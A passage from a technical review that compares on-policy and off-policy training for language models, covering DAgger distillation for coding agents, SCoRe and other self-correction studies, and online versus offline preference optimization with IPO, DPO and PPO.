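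Li and colleagues partly addressed the difference in volume by comparing the 4-billion-parameter students at equal numbers of effective training samples. On 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger rose to 26%. They also measured the reverse KL from student to teacher on text the student had written. With SFT, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The rise under SFT would be expected if further training on the teacher's runs improved the student's fit to those runs but worsened it on other text. It could also be ordinary overfitting to 684 runs. SFT on all of the teacher's valid patches would help to separate these explanations.

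GRPO's weak result is limited evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The untrained students solved few issues, so GRPO had few successes to reinforce, and the training set contained only 293 tasks. Methods with a teacher also taught the students to submit a patch more reliably, which GRPO barely did. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model submitted a patch in 52% of its runs. GRPO raised this to 53%, while SFT raised it to almost 98%.

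On-policy distillation is the closest match to DAgger, with the same number of runs, the same rule for discarding them and the same optimizer settings. Although the student wrote every run entirely by itself, distillation did worse than DAgger. Li and colleagues attribute this to the early rounds, when a weak student rarely gets far enough for the teacher's guidance to be useful. Many of those runs probably ended without a valid patch, so distillation may also have had less data left after filtering. Distillation also gave the student a different signal, because a low score for the student's token does not show what the teacher would have done instead.

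DAgger's advantage over distillation therefore cannot come from more on-policy data. The student never controlled more than about 40% of the turns in training, and at that rate the chance that it controls all of a given stretch of ten turns is about 1 in 10,000. After training, it has to control every turn of the run.

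## Why fine-tuning on correction traces fails to teach self-correction

Software agents got better at recovering from their own mistakes when a stronger model took over and finished the work. Without a stronger model, a developer can fine-tune a model to imitate cases in which it got a problem wrong and then right. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's Gemini models. Fine-tuning taught the models little about correcting themselves, so the researchers developed SCoRe, a reinforcement learning method.

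### Two attempts at every problem

The model answers a problem, then is told that its solution might contain an error and asked to correct any it finds. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model must decide whether to change anything. One problem required finding the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. A model trained with SCoRe first answered 1, then corrected this to 3.

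For math, Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Before training, the second attempt did more harm than good. The model fixed 23 wrong answers but spoiled 79 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%. (Newer models handle such prompts better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that prompting alone improved results for most of the models and tasks it covered.)

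The researchers built two kinds of training data from the model's own responses:

- For STaR, a form of filtered self-training, they sampled many two-attempt traces and kept those in which the model turned a wrong answer into a correct one. They fine-tuned the model on these traces and ran the whole cycle three times.
- For Pair-SFT, they joined wrong responses to correct ones, as if the second were a revision of the first, and fine-tuned the model once.

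The model wrote all of this text itself before each round of training, so the data were on-policy only in the loose sense. To discourage needless changes, the researchers also tried adding pairs in which both answers were correct.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
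| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct pairs added | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with correct pairs added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all 500 problems. STaR alone made the model change even more correct answers to wrong ones. Adding correct pairs prevented most of these changes but also halved the number of wrong answers the model fixed. When the pairs were added to Pair-SFT, the model's second attempt never turned a wrong answer into a right one, or the reverse.

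SCoRe's change of +4.4 points is 15.6 points better than the untrained model's −11.2. Changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones accounts for 14.4 of those points, and fixing more wrong answers accounts for only 1.2, or six problems. A model that repeated its first answer would do 11.2 points better than the untrained model. This split slightly understates SCoRe's improvement at fixing wrong answers, because it had fewer to fix. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with just under 10% for the untrained model.

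SCoRe's advantage over Pair-SFT in self-correction is also smaller than it looks. SCoRe fixed 29 wrong answers and spoiled 7 correct ones, while Pair-SFT fixed 27 and spoiled 18. SCoRe's net gain is 13 problems larger, which is about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two tests as independent. Its final accuracy is 10.2 points higher, but 7.6 of those points come from better first attempts.

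### Correcting someone else's mistakes

To find out why Pair-SFT did so little, Kumar and colleagues tracked how well the model corrected two sets of first attempts during training. One was a fixed set written by the initial model, and the other was written by the model as it trained. The model's correction rate rose on the fixed set, even for problems held out of training, but fell substantially on its own attempts.

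The two measurements differ only in which model wrote the first attempt, so this is direct evidence of the mismatch that motivated DAgger. Fine-tuning changed the model's mistakes, and the corrections it had learned no longer fitted them. Pair-SFT did not raise first-attempt accuracy, which is evidence against the explanation that training removed the easy mistakes and left only hard ones. The final results are less stark than the training curves, since the Pair-SFT model still fixed slightly more of its own wrong answers than the untrained model did.

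A second comparison used programming problems and an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. After training on the MBPP benchmark, the models had to repair faulty MBPP programs written by another Google model, PaLM 2. Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of them and SCoRe 60.6%, up from 47.3% without training. The models then had to write and revise their own programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 problems. Pair-SFT's accuracy fell by 1.8 points between the first attempt and the second, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2.

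That difference is 23 problems, too many to attribute to chance. The gain also has a different source than on MATH. Compared with the untrained model, SCoRe improved the change in accuracy from first to second attempt by 9.2 points, of which 7.3 came from fixing more wrong programs and 1.9 from breaking fewer correct ones. The code result is therefore better evidence that SCoRe taught the model to correct errors, but weaker evidence about the effect of authorship, because the benchmark changed along with the author. Pair-SFT may have done badly on HumanEval partly because its training on MBPP did not carry over to different problems.

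### Behavior collapse

The fine-tuned models often returned their first response with few or no edits. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse", and on-policy data did not prevent it. When they ran ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts and rewarded only the second answer, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped proposing different answers.

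The model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to improve a poor first answer or by learning to give its best answer at once and repeat it. Repeating is easier to learn, and once the model rarely changes an answer, training has few successful revisions to reinforce.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two attempts at problem $x$, and let $r$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stage I maximizes

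$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_2) - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The penalty applies to the first attempt and keeps it close to what the starting model would write. The model can then earn more reward only by revising better. (A much weaker penalty also applies to both attempts throughout training.)

Stage II trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

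$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_1) + r(y_2) + \alpha\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big) - \beta_1\sum_{i=1}^{2}\mathrm{KL}_i\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the divergence from the starting model on attempt $i$. With $\alpha = 10$, as in the experiments, the second attempt earns 11 for fixing a wrong answer, 0 for leaving it wrong, 1 for keeping a correct answer and −10 for changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Training credits each attempt only with its own reward, so getting the first answer wrong on purpose earns nothing, even if the second attempt fixes it.

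The second attempt's reward can also be written as $11\,r(y_2) - 10\,r(y_1)$, and $r(y_1)$ is already fixed when the second attempt begins. The bonus therefore makes the second attempt's correctness count eleven times as much, relative to the first attempt and the penalty, but on average it does not favor changing an answer over keeping it.

Kumar and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on MATH:

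| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Reinforcement learning on single attempts gave the best first answers but did not teach the model to revise them. Removing Stage I or the bonus reduced the net change by about 10 problems, so each seems to help, though the test is too small to show how much. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) later used a similar training order for models that write code to reproduce charts, training the second attempt first and then both attempts.

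In the last row, STaR, a form of filtered imitation, replaces REINFORCE, the reinforcement learning algorithm in SCoRe, starting from the same Stage I model. Kumar and colleagues read the lower scores as a sign that on-policy samples are especially important for self-correction. But STaR also samples from the model, only in larger batches. It discards failed attempts, whereas REINFORCE learns from them too, for instance by lowering the probability of a revision that spoiled a correct answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from fresher data and how much from learning from failures. SCoRe also wasn't strictly on-policy in some experiments, where Stage II included first attempts from the base model as well. This helped when training data were limited.

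### Better correction data

If Pair-SFT fails because the mistakes in its data stop matching the ones the model makes, a trainer could try to cover the mistakes the model will make. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this for four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They put artificial errors into a fifth of the worked solutions and followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models to produce those words and the correct step, but not the error.

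The researchers based the artificial errors on those made by models trained only on clean solutions. Given 10,000 samples at the same point in a multiplication, their error generator reproduced at least 95% of these natural errors exactly. The training still failed to carry over:

- In multiplication, the Qwen model corrected 99% of artificial errors but only 40% of natural ones.
- In Sudoku, it recognized 94% of artificial errors but only 8% of natural ones.
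- Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

When a model recognized an error but failed to fix it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between artificial and natural errors, but part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Artificial errors fall on random steps, most of which the model can do, so it corrects them by writing what it would have written anyway. It can't do this with natural errors, which fall on the steps it gets wrong. This would explain why the models repeated their mistakes. It explains the Sudoku result less well, because checking a move against the board is much easier than finding one. The study also had no reinforcement learning group, so it doesn't show that training on natural errors would have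 worked better.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) reports an apparently opposite result. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer and compared how often the model still reached the correct answer. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces from reasoning models shrank this gap by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank it by 89% on average, without training.

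The models could evidently correct many of these errors, and a little imitation training got one of them to do so. But Tsui had planted the errors, so the result matches the half of Wu and colleagues' experiment that succeeded. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's errors, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Traces with genuine mistakes did not help either. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by the reasoning model Qwen3-8B to about 6,000 math problems. For each problem, one trace corrected a wrong answer and another only confirmed a correct one. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models on mixtures with 0% to 100% corrective traces. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next answer was correct stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen2.5, with no upward trend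 as the share of corrective traces grew. However, the mistakes were Qwen3-8B's, so the fine-tuned models were again learning to correct mistakes that were not their own.

Imitation teaches a model to attempt corrections. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B learned from artificial examples to interrupt itself and try again. As the share of these examples grew, the model attempted corrections more often, but its success rate did not improve.

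### Where reasoning models got the habit

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models and found that models picked it up more often from fine-tuning on reasoning traces than from reinforcement learning, which many researchers had credited with teaching it. Of 18 models that went straight to reinforcement learning from a base model that hardly used the word, only one began to write it regularly, though accuracy on MATH rose by a median of 42.9 points. Of 14 models that started from similar bases and were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 began to write it regularly.

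In the open model OLMo-3, the word went from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, when its developers included reasoning traces in the data. OLMo-3's published reinforcement learning recipe then made the word even more frequent, as did the recipe for MiMo, another open model whose base version already used it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained. R1-Zero is the best-known case of a model said to have discovered reflection through reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn the habit from off-policy text, and reinforcement learning can then make it more frequent.

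A model can write "wait" without correcting a mistake. Kang and colleagues analyzed eight reasoning models and found that over 90% of their reflections after a first answer confirmed that answer. They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger one, while the contribution of later reflections rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. We would expect this from behavior collapse, although the measure misses corrections made before the first full answer, such as removing a stray 9 before adding up the primes.

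Outcome rewards can teach backtracking in theory. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) studies a model that searches a maze with $W$ branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch has $K$ stages, with $L$ parallel links per stage. Demonstrations of the shortest route never enter a dead end, so fine-tuning on them does not change how the model behaves when it has to turn back. The fine-tuned model wanders, and its search takes time of order $WL^K$. A model trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long routes learns to go straight back, and its search takes time of order $WK$. With 5 links per stage and 15 stages, $L^K$ is about 30 billion.

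A fresh copy of the original model becomes as efficient as the reinforcement learner when it is fine-tuned on the learner's routes. In the maze, demonstrations are enough if they include dead ends, no matter which model reached them. But every dead end in the maze requires the same correction, turning back. Pair-SFT failed in mathematics, where different mistakes need different corrections.

Reinforcement learning also needs some existing ability to build on. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three models on Korean math problems and then showed them incorrect solutions to problems they had failed. The models corrected 2% to 29% of them, depending on the model and benchmark. Reinforcement learning worked better after fine-tuning connected the models' existing English reasoning to Korean. That fine-tuning used solutions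 written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so here off-policy data prepared the model for on-policy training.

The situations a model encounters in training also matter. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) reproduced SCoRe on two newer models and had other models argue against their answers. When Qwen3-8B was right and the challenger was wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the correct answer 53.4% of the time before training and 49.6% after SCoRe. The training run lasted 250 steps, compared with 3,000 in the original, but it did improve the model's first answers.

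Abbasloo and Cheng also tried a method in which Qwen3-8B answers, writes an argument against its own answer, judges that argument and answers again. Training rewards the two answers and the judgment but not the argument. After training, the model kept 89.4% of its correct answers against wrong challenges, but its acceptance of correct challenges fell from 84.0% to 58.3%. A version trained without the reward for judging the argument correctly still kept 83.2% of its correct answers. Because this method and SCoRe both train on the model's own text and check its answers automatically, most of the difference in their results probably comes from practice with opposing arguments, which SCoRe's training never included.

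## Preference training with the same loss and different samples

SCoRe and Pair-SFT used different losses as well as different data, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. Preference training allows a cleaner test, because a loss such as DPO works with either a fixed dataset or pairs of responses the model has just generated. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the loss the same and changed the source of the pairs.

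### One loss, two sources of pairs

They used IPO, a close relative of DPO. Let $d(y)$ be DPO's implied reward for a response without the factor $\beta$, which is the change in the response's log-probability since preference training began. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\Big(d(y_w) - d(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, while the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed gap. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the experiments, that gap is 5. Training reaches it when the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is $e^5$, or about 148, times what it was at the start.

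The experiments used four public datasets of human comparisons. One covers summaries, two cover the helpfulness and harmlessness of an assistant, and the fourth comes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. The procedure for each dataset was:

1. Train a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human comparisons. Let it stand in for human judgment from then on, and have it relabel every pair.
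2. For the offline run, train a T5 language model with 770 million parameters directly on the relabeled pairs.
3. For the online run, first train a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the relabeled pairs. Then let the policy write two responses to each prompt, have the smaller preference model pick the better one, and train the policy on the result.
4. Compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed, strong policy, using the large preference model as the judge.

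Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model. In both, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from that model, because training too hard on an imperfect signal eventually makes the responses worse. Tang and colleagues therefore compared policies with the same KL divergence from the starting model. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

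Two features of the design should have helped offline training. The researchers tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online runs. The offline labels also came directly from the large preference model, while the online labels came from a smaller model whose labels sometimes differed from the large model's.

Using KL as the budget works the other way. When the square in the IPO loss is multiplied out, it contains the terms $d(y_w)^2$ and $d(y_l)^2$, which penalize large changes in probability. If the current policy wrote the responses, the average gradient of this penalty is

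$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \tfrac{1}{2} d(y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[d(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

so online IPO directly limits the KL that serves as the budget. With a fixed dataset, the same terms limit only changes to the responses in that dataset. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, point out this difference for a related loss, AGRO. We should therefore expect online runs to use their KL budget more efficiently. Their higher peaks are stronger evidence, because a peak counts the best win rate at any KL.

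### Replaying an online run out of order

Online training might do better only because it covers more of the useful responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labeled pair from an online run. Training a fresh copy of the starting model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences. The researchers then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline. The shuffled data contain the same prompts, responses and labels, so they have the same coverage as the online data.

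Shuffling removed most of the online advantage on three of the four datasets, where the shuffled data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, the shuffled data brought the policy close to the online result.

The smaller preference model also labeled the shuffled pairs. Having a separate judge is therefore not enough to match online training with this loss, even if learning to judge responses is easier than learning to write them.

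The effect probably occurs because a pair teaches a model most when the model might write the responses in it. Late in an online run, both responses in a pair might be good summaries that the starting model would almost never produce. If shuffling puts that pair first, IPO can raise the probability of one summary relative to the other while both stay extremely improbable, so the model's output hardly changes. In the online run, the model trains on the pair when it often writes similar summaries.

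However, shuffling changes the match between the data and the current policy and also destroys the run's progression from weak responses to strong ones. That gradual improvement might help even if the responses came from a different model. Training a model with different starting parameters on the saved pairs in their original order would help to separate the two explanations.

### Better responses and better judges

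Weak responses in the fixed datasets might also limit offline training. Tang and colleagues tested this by generating both responses in every pair with the final online policy and labeling the pairs with the large preference model. Offline training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the one that had generated the responses.

This result makes sense because IPO learns from the difference between two responses instead of imitating good ones, and two strong responses share most of what makes them good. If both solutions to the primes problem reach 77 and one shows its running totals, the pair can teach the model to show running totals but does little to teach it addition.

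Other combinations worked better. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from the online policy after 800 training steps were more useful than pairs from the online policy at 800 and 4,000 steps, although both sets contrasted a weaker policy with a stronger one. The original dataset, whose responses had been used to fine-tune the starting model, also did well. Having at least one response in each pair close to what the starting model would write seems to have mattered more than high quality or strong contrast.

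How accurately a policy ranked responses did not predict how well it wrote them, which counts against a third possible explanation, that offline policies are worse at ranking. Under IPO, a policy can rank any two responses by their $d(y)$. The separate preference models ranked 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies reached about 70% at best. But online policies ranked slightly fewer than half the pairs in the fixed dataset correctly and still wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline policies, too, there was little correlation between ranking accuracy and response quality.

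An offline policy can get better at ranking responses without getting better at generating them, because the loss depends only on the gap between two responses. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a probability of 0.01. Training can reach a target gap of 5 in log-probability by cutting the preferred response to 0.005 and the rejected one to 0.000034. About 0.015 of probability then moves to other responses, which may be good or bad. In the experiments, preferred responses from the fixed dataset became less likely in every run, and the drop was largest in the offline runs.

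### When coverage explains more of the gap

Tang and colleagues got different results when they replaced IPO with a simpler best-of-two loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which is SFT on the better response of each pair. Online training still beat offline training on two of the three tasks, but training on shuffled data now closely matched online training. On the third task, Chatbot Arena, ordinary offline training did about as well as online training, or slightly better at high KL.

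With this loss, the advantage of online training came from which responses the data contained, and their order hardly mattered. That makes sense, because a model that copies a good response can learn from everything in it. It also fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that SFT on text from an expert with the same starting weights can match the expert. But an online run produced the shuffled dataset, so the result does not show that online sampling is unnecessary.

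Order also mattered less for larger policies. Tang and colleagues repeated the IPO experiments with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, training on shuffled data came much closer to matching online training as the policy grew. The result on the third, Chatbot Arena, was unclear. The gap between online training and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly. All the policies were small by current standards, so these experiments don't show whether order still matters for the largest models.

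The evidence from Tang and colleagues indicates that coverage alone does not explain the gap for small policies trained with a contrastive loss, which compares two responses. Coverage explains much more of the gap when the model copies the better response or the policy is larger. This evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that on-policy sampling is essential.

### What a fixed set of pairs leaves undetermined

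A small example from Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, shows how a contrastive loss can go wrong. A prompt has three possible responses. The starting model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the new policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

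$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum whenever $b = 0$. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always produces the first. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty rules that policy out, because its reverse KL from the starting model is infinite. Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a test with small neural networks, where DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it appeared in none of the comparisons.

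*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a general condition on coverage. It assumes that the starting model wrote the pairs, and measures coverage much as Zhang and colleagues do, by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and responses. DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if this ratio stays below some constant for every policy that training might produce. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL of the starting model, because it can use its own samples to measure and limit the KL.

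The stronger condition is very demanding for text. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and responses of 10 tokens, there are $10^{20}$ possible responses, so the starting model must give at least one of them a probability of $10^{-20}$ or less. If training could produce a policy that always writes that response, the constant must be at least $10^{20}$. The weaker condition can also be hard to meet. A policy within a KL of 1 of the starting model can write a particular response 10% of the time, even if the starting model writes it tens of thousands of times less often.

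Song and colleagues used this analysis to design HyPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs with DPO but has the current model generate extra, unlabeled responses to estimate and limit the KL. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared HyPO with ordinary offline DPO on two 8-billion-parameter models and two datasets. HyPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, by 2.3 to 3.9 points in three of the four combinations and by almost nothing in the fourth. These gains suggest that on-policy text can help even when it adds no information about which responses are better.

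### Fresh samples and negative updates

A trainer can also improve a policy by lowering the probability of bad responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) separated this "negative gradient" from on-policy sampling in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. DPO and IPO have a negative gradient even when they use fixed data. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also has one, but it trains on the policy's own samples. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) only imitates responses, giving more weight to those with higher rewards.

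The researchers compared these methods on three artificial tasks with known rewards. In the first, the policy chose 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the starting policy rarely chose the best ones. The other two rewarded a language model for writing as little as possible. In the last task, they also shortened most responses in the preference data, so the data no longer resembled the starting model's output.

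| Method | Source of responses | Negative gradient | Token task: reward | Short responses: length | Short responses, skewed data: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | Fixed data | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| PPO | Current policy | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| RWR | Current policy | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Current policy | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The first and last rows use the same type of loss. On-policy data helped in the token task and in the task with skewed data, although offline results varied widely in the skewed task. In the middle task, both versions learned to write one-token responses, but the on-policy version took 0.4 hours and the offline version took 1.3. Offline DPO produced shorter responses than PPO and RWR in both length tasks, so on-policy sampling does not make up for a less effective loss.

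On-policy data made little difference when the best responses were already common. Another task gave the highest reward to responses close to the dataset's average length of 203 tokens. In that task, fresh and stale samples gave similar results, and DPO did no better than SFT trained on the preferred responses.

Tajwar and colleagues explain the benefits of fresh samples and negative gradients through reverse KL. Take two responses that the policy currently writes with the same probability $p$, and let the ideal policy give them probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. In a simple model in which training adjusts each response separately, one step with learning rate $\eta$ widens the gap between their log-probabilities by

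$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q_1 - q_2) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p\,\ln\frac{q_1}{q_2}$$

If $p = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.4$ and $q_2 = 0.001$, the forward step is $0.40\eta$ and the reverse step is $0.60\eta$. But if the policy writes each response only once in 1,000 attempts, the reverse step shrinks to $0.006\eta$ while the forward step stays the same. An on-policy learner therefore has trouble learning a rare response directly, and has to reach it gradually through better responses that it already writes fairly often.

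### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on larger models and harder tasks. Their main comparison changes both the algorithm and the source of the data, but one of their safety experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on safe responses and then trained it with DPO. After training on pairs from a public dataset, the model gave safe responses 71.8% of the time. When the model wrote its own pairs and a reward model labeled them, the rate rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

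The labels changed along with the responses, so on-policy text may not account for all of the improvement. Filtering the off-policy pairs also helped. When the researchers removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, DPO on the remaining public data reached 95.8% safe responses, more than the first round of on-policy data. Both approaches made the model less helpful. With PPO, the same starting model gave 99.6% safe responses and was much more helpful.

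On programming problems, repeated rounds of DPO failed even though test cases labeled the programs almost perfectly. These are the results for Code Llama with 34 billion parameters:

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | – | – | 0.0% |
| DPO in repeated rounds | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

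The APPS figures are the shares of problems solved by at least one of five programs. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted up to ten.

The iterative DPO data for APPS were only partly on-policy. The model wrote five programs per problem, and if all five failed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Such a pair may teach the model to recognize someone else's style more than to solve the problem. PPO used no such pairs, but it also differed from DPO in learning from a reward for each program and sampling continually. The comparison shows that repeated rounds of DPO are not always enough, but it doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

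Sampling from the current policy does not guarantee an improvement either. Basic PPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the reward signal raised it to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. Scores differed more between good and bad versions of PPO than between PPO and DPO.

### The kind of task matters

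Li and Khashabi held the DPO loss fixed and asked where on-policy data help. Their off-policy data came from UltraFeedback, which contains many models' responses to 60,000 prompts. For the on-policy data, the starting model wrote several responses to each of the same prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The starting model wrote all its responses before training began, so they were on-policy only in the loose sense.

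When training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy data gave win rates that were 5.7 points higher on math prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding prompts. Off-policy data did better on creative writing, by 2.9 points, and on personal recommendations, by 3.3 points. Across all AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, the two were nearly equal, at 27.3% for on-policy data and 27.9% for off-policy data. When training started from Tulu 3, the win rate was 15.2% with on-policy data and 14.2% with off-policy data.

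This pattern fits the results of Tang and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, where users ask for many kinds of help and the online advantage was small. The pattern may arise because a model learns most about a calculation from its own mistakes, while other writers can show it styles and ideas that it would not produce itself. The evidence for a difference between categories is limited because each category contains only part of the benchmark's prompts, and even the math score is based on which of two answers a language model prefers, not on whether the answer is correct.

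Mixing the two sources worked better than using either alone. With the same number of training pairs, half from each source, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose to 29.4% for Llama and 20.6% for Tulu 3. Variety alone does not seem to explain the gain. When Li and Khashabi varied the starting model's own responses more by raising the sampling temperature, the win rate fell slightly, and asking the model for different answers lowered it to 21.4%.

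Response quality may be a better explanation. UltraFeedback includes responses by GPT-4, which was much more capable than the models being trained. When the researchers trained on only part of UltraFeedback, choosing the pairs with the highest rewards usually worked better than choosing the pairs to which the starting model gave the highest probability. For general requests, training on a good response from another model can evidently help more than training on one that the starting model was likely to produce.

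### How stale the samples can be

In semi-online training, the model writes a batch of responses, trains on them for a number of updates, and then writes a new batch. The practical question is how far the policy can move before its old responses stop being useful.

Tang and colleagues tested this indirectly by shuffling the saved online data to different degrees. A little shuffling made no noticeable difference, but performance dropped once the pairs were far enough out of order. Slightly stale responses can therefore be almost as good as fresh ones.

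Tajwar and colleagues varied how stale the training responses were. The policy generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time, and each PPO update used 64 of them. With 256, the policy was updated four times before generating more, so the last update used responses from a policy three updates old. Even this short delay slowed learning when the target was very short responses, far from the model's usual output, but it made almost no difference when the target was the average length.

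PPO learned about as well when it reused each response for eight updates as when it used each response once, probably because it ignores responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. An algorithm that imitates the best of several responses doesn't ignore such responses. It learned faster with two updates per response than with one, but too many updates made it worse. The KL between the current policy and the one that generated the responses is a better measure of staleness than the number of updates alone, because a single update can change a policy a little or a lot.

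The loss also affects how much staleness a trainer can tolerate. AGRO relies on the equation behind DPO, under which the best policy has the same difference between reward and implied reward for every response to a prompt. AGRO's loss is the variance of this difference for the policy being trained, and the responses can come from any source. In a small example where the starting model wrote all the data, AGRO converged to the best policy, but the usual reinforcement learning update with a KL penalty did not. Some of the harm from off-policy data may therefore come from using it with a loss designed for on-policy data. AGRO's guarantee requires a data source that gives some probability to every response the starting model could write, but a finite dataset will contain only a tiny fraction of them.

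## Whether the learned reward model explains the gap

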